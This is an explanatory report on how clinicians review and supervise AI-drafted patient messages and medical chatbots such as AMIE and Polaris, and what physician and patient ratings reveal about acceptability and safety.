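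This comparison limits what readers can conclude from the 25–26%. Experienced clinicians wrote the replies that scored 0.24 and presumably considered them fit to send. A low score can therefore mean that a draft is unacceptable or only that another clinician would have written something different. A high score doesn't prove that a draft is safe either, because the clinician's own reply may have missed a warning sign.

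The three clinicians agreed much more on which themes to cover (0.62) than on the content, but they often disagreed on whether to include a contingency plan. For about half of the messages, at least one clinician explained what to do if things got worse and at least one did not. Some clinicians told the researchers that these plans burden patients more than they help.

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt to individual clinicians. This would probably reduce editing, and it seems harmless for greetings and tone, but it could be a mistake for safety advice. A doctor who never tells patients when to call back would receive drafts that also leave this out, and would see no reason to edit them. A hospital could instead personalise the style and set a common standard for warnings.

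### Drafts with better access to the chart

In the most recent comparison, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, two systems that can search a patient's records scored much higher than Epic's drafts. The Mayo Clinic manages both. In each system, one model searched the hospital's records and its radiation oncology database, and a second model, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote the reply.

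The six raters did not know which system had written each draft. Only one was a practising physician, with 12 years' experience. The others were three residents or fellows, an advanced practice provider and a nurse. All six could consult the patients' records.

| | Epic | Mayo with GPT-4.1 | Mayo with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing effort, from 1 (none) to 4 (major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

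Clinicians thought that about 70% of the Mayo systems' drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. In the live pilots, by contrast, clinicians edited nearly every draft. Newer models and better access to records probably explain part of the difference. The study also excluded messages that depended on information the systems couldn't see, such as an attached photograph. Clinicians may also be more willing to say that a draft needs no editing when it won't be sent to a patient.

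All three systems wrote worse drafts for harder messages. Epic's completeness score fell by 0.26 for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale, while the Mayo systems' barely changed. A clinic that tested Epic's drafts mainly on easy questions would overestimate how complete they are on hard ones. The same clinicians rated the difficulty and scored the drafts, so the link may partly reflect stricter scoring of replies to messages they found hard.

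Good ratings did not rule out clinical errors. All three systems recommended testing one man's prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker for prostate cancer, every six months, which was wrong for him. One Gemini draft listed medication that wasn't in the patient's chart, and another unnecessarily told a patient to fast before a PSA test. The researchers did not check every draft for errors, so the error rate is unknown. Reviewers also agreed less about correctness (weighted kappa 0.25) than about empathy (0.61), so a single clinician's view that a draft needs no editing is least reliable on correctness, which matters most for safety.

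The nurse often commented that the treating physician should see a reply before it went out. The same draft can therefore be acceptable for a physician to send but not for a nurse to send alone.

### What physicians said they were accepting

Physicians interviewed for *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cared as much about who controls the final message as about the quality of the draft. All 21 had used Epic's drafting tool for at least three months at the University of California, Irvine, and 16 had practiced for ten years or more.

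Most clinicians had no ethical objection to the drafts as long as a physician reviewed each one before sending it. One wanted "control over what is going to be sent in my name". Another compared the drafts to replies that a nurse or resident writes and a physician signs off. Several opposed fully automatic replies, partly because they worried about patients' safety.

The physicians accepted a process that included careful review, which doesn't show that they would accept the same drafts without it. One worried that overworked medical assistants would "just point and click". The interviews rely on physicians' accounts of their own habits, and volunteers for a pilot may be more favourable to AI than their colleagues.

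Some physicians thought a disclaimer on AI-drafted messages was enough, while others wanted patients to consent first. A psychiatrist avoided AI drafts or removed the disclaimer for patients who were paranoid about technology. So for some physicians, whether a draft is acceptable depends partly on how the patient would feel about AI having written it.

### What the drafting systems learned from

Only the Dartmouth study describes any preference training of its own:

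| System | How the team adapted it | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford pilot, Garcia and colleagues | GPT-4 with prompts and parts of the patient's record | None described |
| GPT-4, Chen and colleagues | Prompts | None described |
| CLAIR, Liu and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on clinicians' replies | None described |
| TADPOLE, Seegmiller and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8,000, written by language models |
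| Mayo systems, *Retrospective Comparison* | Prompts and searches of the patient's records | None described |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 for general use, including on people's preferences, before any hospital used it. The results for these systems therefore can't show whether training on physicians' choices makes drafts more acceptable.

Hospitals already hold data that could help to answer this question. When a clinician edits a drafted reply, the draft and the final version form a preference pair, with the final version as the preferred answer. Collecting these pairs would take no extra time, but clinicians who edit in a hurry may miss errors. If a doctor corrects the greeting but overlooks a false reassurance about swollen ankles, the preferred answer will still contain that reassurance.

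Developers could reduce this problem by having clinicians label a sample of their edits as safety, accuracy or style corrections. They could also have a second senior clinician review some of the drafts that were sent unchanged, without knowing what the first clinician did. If each draft had a reward score, developers could then check whether the drafts corrected for safety had received low scores.

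## Clinician review before and during direct contact with patients

When patients read a model's answers directly, clinicians cannot correct the answers first, but they can test the system before patients use it, watch conversations as they happen, or check them soon afterwards. A study of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's system for diagnostic conversations, combined several of these checks at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

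### A physician watching every conversation

From April to November 2025, adults with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe these checks:

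| Stage | Who checked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | Clinical experts | Gave feedback that the developers used to refine AMIE's prompts |
| Booking | Clinic triage staff | Ruled out patients who needed emergency care |
| After the first ten patients | Hospital study staff | Paused recruitment and read every transcript |
| During each conversation | One of seven board-certified internists | Watched on a shared screen, ready to stop the chat |
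| Straight after it | The same internist | Corrected errors and answered the patient's concerns |
| At the appointment | An attending, resident or nurse practitioner | Received the transcript and a summary |
| Eight weeks later | Three internists | Read the patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis |

The researchers did not change the protocol after the pause. Ten conversations without a serious problem are reassuring, but they can't rule out a failure rate of 25%.

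The supervising internists had to stop a conversation if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the interaction, or potential for clinical harm. They also had to stop it if the patient asked. None of the 100 completed conversations met these criteria.

The analysis published in *The Lancet* covers the 98 patients who also attended their appointments. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, supervisors flagged one hallucination (an invented or false statement) and clarified clinical information in five cases.

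### What zero safety stops can rule out

By the rule of three, no stops in 98 conversations is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. This limit combines two versions of AMIE, and for either version alone it is about 6%. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, and the paper describes no second pilot before the change.

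The supervisors' corrections are more informative than the fact that they stopped no conversations, because they could correct mistakes in the debrief and had little reason to interrupt over an error that could wait a few minutes. They added or corrected something in five or six of the 98 conversations, depending on whether the hallucination occurred in one of the five conversations that needed clarification.

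The study's preprint lists only three such remarks, so the journal version appears to count more broadly. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another supervisor explained when to seek emergency care. Without a supervisor, that patient might have finished the chat without knowing which changes meant they should go to hospital. The third remark corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A conversation can therefore pass all four stop criteria and still lack something a physician thinks the patient needs.

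The study also kept AMIE away from some of the hardest cases. It excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and no patient needed emergency care. Two people still raised an excluded problem during the chat because their concern differed from the reason recorded for their visit. The researchers removed both from the study, but a public service would have to handle such conversations safely.

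Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe.

### What the other clinicians accepted

The supervisors did not mark each message as fit or unfit to send. If they had, the study would have produced a large set of physician verdicts on text that real patients read.

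Eight board-certified internists rated the quality of the conversations afterwards. They also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE could not examine patients or see their records, which may explain part of that difference.

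Each plan's score was the median of three internists' ratings. The median is a reasonable way to compare average quality, but it would hide an objection if two internists thought a plan was safe and one thought it was dangerous. A clinic deciding whether to release the plan would want to know why that doctor objected. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so these ratings don't show how AMIE would perform if it recommended treatment to them directly.

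Patients saw AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses. The eventual diagnosis was among the first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases and came first in 55. A medically reasonable list can still upset a patient. TechTarget reports that one clinician thought a patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility. A reviewer who checked only whether lymphoma was plausible would miss this problem.

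The treating clinicians were a less dependable check than the supervisors. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. The surveys therefore show that the clinician read at least one of them beforehand for only 44 visits, fewer than half of the total. In 33 of those 44, the clinicians found the material helpful for preparing.

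AMIE's results provide little evidence about reward models trained on physician preferences, because Google adapted Gemini for the study through prompts and a structured sequence of conversation stages, without any medical fine-tuning. The study shows how clinicians can supervise an AI system's direct contact with patients, but not whether training the system on their choices would reduce the corrections they need to make.

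### Checking after the patient has read the reply

Having a physician watch every conversation is thorough but takes a lot of physician time. Brodeur and colleagues describe other services that check replies shortly after patients read them. Alan Health requires a physician to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot, a therapy chatbot, monitored all of the chatbot's responses and contacted patients who received inappropriate ones.

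Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the possible error. If a chatbot told the woman on amlodipine that her swollen ankles were harmless, a doctor who called her 15 minutes later could probably correct the mistake in time. If it told her to take several extra tablets immediately, she might have swallowed them before the doctor called.

Ratings collected this way could be useful for training, because a physician gives an absolute judgement of a reply that a real patient has received. But a hurried physician may miss errors, as with edited drafts.

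### Three rounds of review for patients' questions

Clinicians can also review a sample of outputs before patients see any. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write questions that patients could ask their doctors about laboratory results. The models' input was the anonymised records of nine older patients, including diagnoses and medication.

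Three board-certified family physicians judged whether each question was clearly phrased and clinically valid. They also rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it was for primary care, how much it mattered for the patient's health, and how willing they would be to answer it. The team then revised the prompts:

| Round | What the physicians reviewed | What the team changed next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 questions for three patients, one physician per patient | Focused on abnormal results, linked them to diagnoses and drugs, simplified the language and set a limit of 20 questions per patient |
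| 2 | 120 questions for six patients, all three physicians | Added examples of good and bad questions and more detailed instructions |
| 3 | 240 questions for nine patients, all three physicians | Chose 30 questions for a patient survey |

In the first round, the physicians judged 90.5% of the questions valid. One invalid question wrongly connected a patient's insulin with their level of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. For the same three patients in round 2, the paper reports that all 60 questions were valid. That figure appears to use only one physician's verdict on each question, because the full results show much less agreement. These are the shares of GPT-4o's questions that each physician considered valid:

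| Physician | Round 2 | Round 3, same six patients | Round 3, three new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% | 61% |

Reviewing alone, the first or second physician would have passed almost every question. The third would have rejected more than a quarter of them overall, and more than a third of those for the new patients. All three were board-certified, so the gap isn't simply between trainees and qualified doctors. The changes between rounds 2 and 3 made no statistically significant difference to any physician's ratings.

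The physicians also rated questions from LLaMA 3.2, a small open model, for the three new patients. All three physicians rated its questions higher on average than GPT-4o's for appropriateness, importance and willingness to answer, although some of the differences could be due to chance. But the third physician considered only 43% of LLaMA 3.2's questions valid, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's (p = 0.06). A developer who chose a model by its average ratings could therefore pick the one whose questions this physician would reject more often.

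He and colleagues then showed a selection of GPT-4o's questions to 134 adults with chronic conditions, favouring questions the physicians had rated well. Each person read ten questions written for a hypothetical patient. They generally found the questions understandable but rated them somewhat lower for usefulness. No one took the questions to an appointment as part of the study, so it can't show whether patients would use them or doctors would welcome them there.

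He and colleagues improved the outputs by changing prompts rather than by training a model on the physicians' ratings. They conclude that clinicians still need to review the questions before patients receive them. A poor question is less dangerous than poor advice because a doctor has a chance to answer it.

### Polaris and the move to automatic supervision

Polaris, made by Hippocratic AI, talks with patients by voice about topics such as taking medication and preparing for procedures, but does not diagnose. One language model leads the conversation, while others check details such as drug doses and laboratory results.

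*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the system's developer, describes training the system on real healthcare conversations and on simulated ones between nurses and patient actors. Clinicians took part in the training, which also included reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes Polaris's training closer than AMIE's to the use of reward models trained on physician preferences, although nurses rather than senior physicians provided many of the professional examples.

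To evaluate Polaris, the company recruited more than 1,100 licensed nurses and more than 130 licensed physicians to talk to it while posing as patients. They rated it on medical safety, readiness for clinical use, patient education, conversation quality and bedside manner. The company reports that Polaris performed on par with human nurses overall.

This is a much larger group of clinicians than most studies use, and a readiness rating is fairly close to a judgment of acceptability. But an average that matches nurses' doesn't show how many calls were unsafe. Clinicians who pose as patients may also mention important symptoms that a real patient might leave out. An independent evaluation would be stronger evidence, since the company has a commercial interest in a good result.

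In Polaris, software does much of the supervision that physicians did in the AMIE study. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a later paper from the company, describes more than 30 supervisor models. Some check for overdoses or unsuitable over-the-counter drugs, and others decide whether to escalate a high-risk case. The original design also brings in a human supervisor when necessary.

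Automatic supervision allows the company to handle far more calls, but the nurse may only hear about problems the software detects. If a supervisor model fails to recognise breathlessness as a warning sign, the nurse may never learn that the patient mentioned it. The company could estimate how often this happens by having senior clinicians listen to a random sample of calls the software did not escalate.

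### Who signs for the system

In England, NHS clinical safety standards make a named clinician responsible for part of this decision. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. The organisation must record possible hazards, decide how to control them, and explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. The officer reviews and approves that case.

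One hazard of a chatbot that answers the woman on amlodipine would be false reassurance to a patient with heart failure. A control might be to transfer anyone with swollen ankles to a nurse. The officer would then need evidence that the transfer works, including how often the chatbot fails to make it. A test with patients who have heart failure could provide that evidence, but a win rate wouldn't.

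The officer approves a system and its safeguards, not each reply, so approval doesn't mean that senior clinicians would accept every answer the system gives. If the model changed, as it did halfway through the AMIE study, the evidence would need to be reviewed again.

### Patients notice different things

Physicians rated AMIE higher than patients did on how well it understood and addressed patients' concerns, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, although most would be happy to use it again. The patients answered after their debrief with a physician, so even these ratings may partly reflect the physician's help.

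Patients can struggle to judge medical advice. In a randomised trial described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people tried to identify an illness and decide what to do in scenarios written by doctors. Those who used language models made no better decisions than those who relied on other sources, such as online searches. The language model users often didn't know what information to give the model, and found it hard to pick out the best course of action when its answers mixed good and bad advice.

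Patients' ratings of real doctors show a similar limit. *What Makes a Good Doctor Response?* (Cosma, Dumitrache and Radoi, 2026) analysed 77,334 written replies on a Romanian telemedicine platform to predict which would receive a thumbs-up, treating a thumbs-down and no rating as the same outcome. The patient's rating history was the most useful predictor, and the text of the reply mattered less. Patients who had often given a thumbs-up before were likely to do so again.

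Of the text features, politeness and cautious wording were most strongly associated with a thumbs-up, but no feature had a correlation much above 0.15, which would account for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn which patients rate generously and which phrases they like, without learning which replies are safe.

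Patients may also reject an answer that clinicians would accept. Cosma and colleagues cite research in which people found the same medical advice less trustworthy and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved. They were also less willing to follow it.

However, some of what patients like is medically useful. On the Romanian platform, replies containing questions were slightly more likely to receive a thumbs-up. A chatbot that asked the woman on amlodipine whether she was short of breath might therefore please both her and her doctor.
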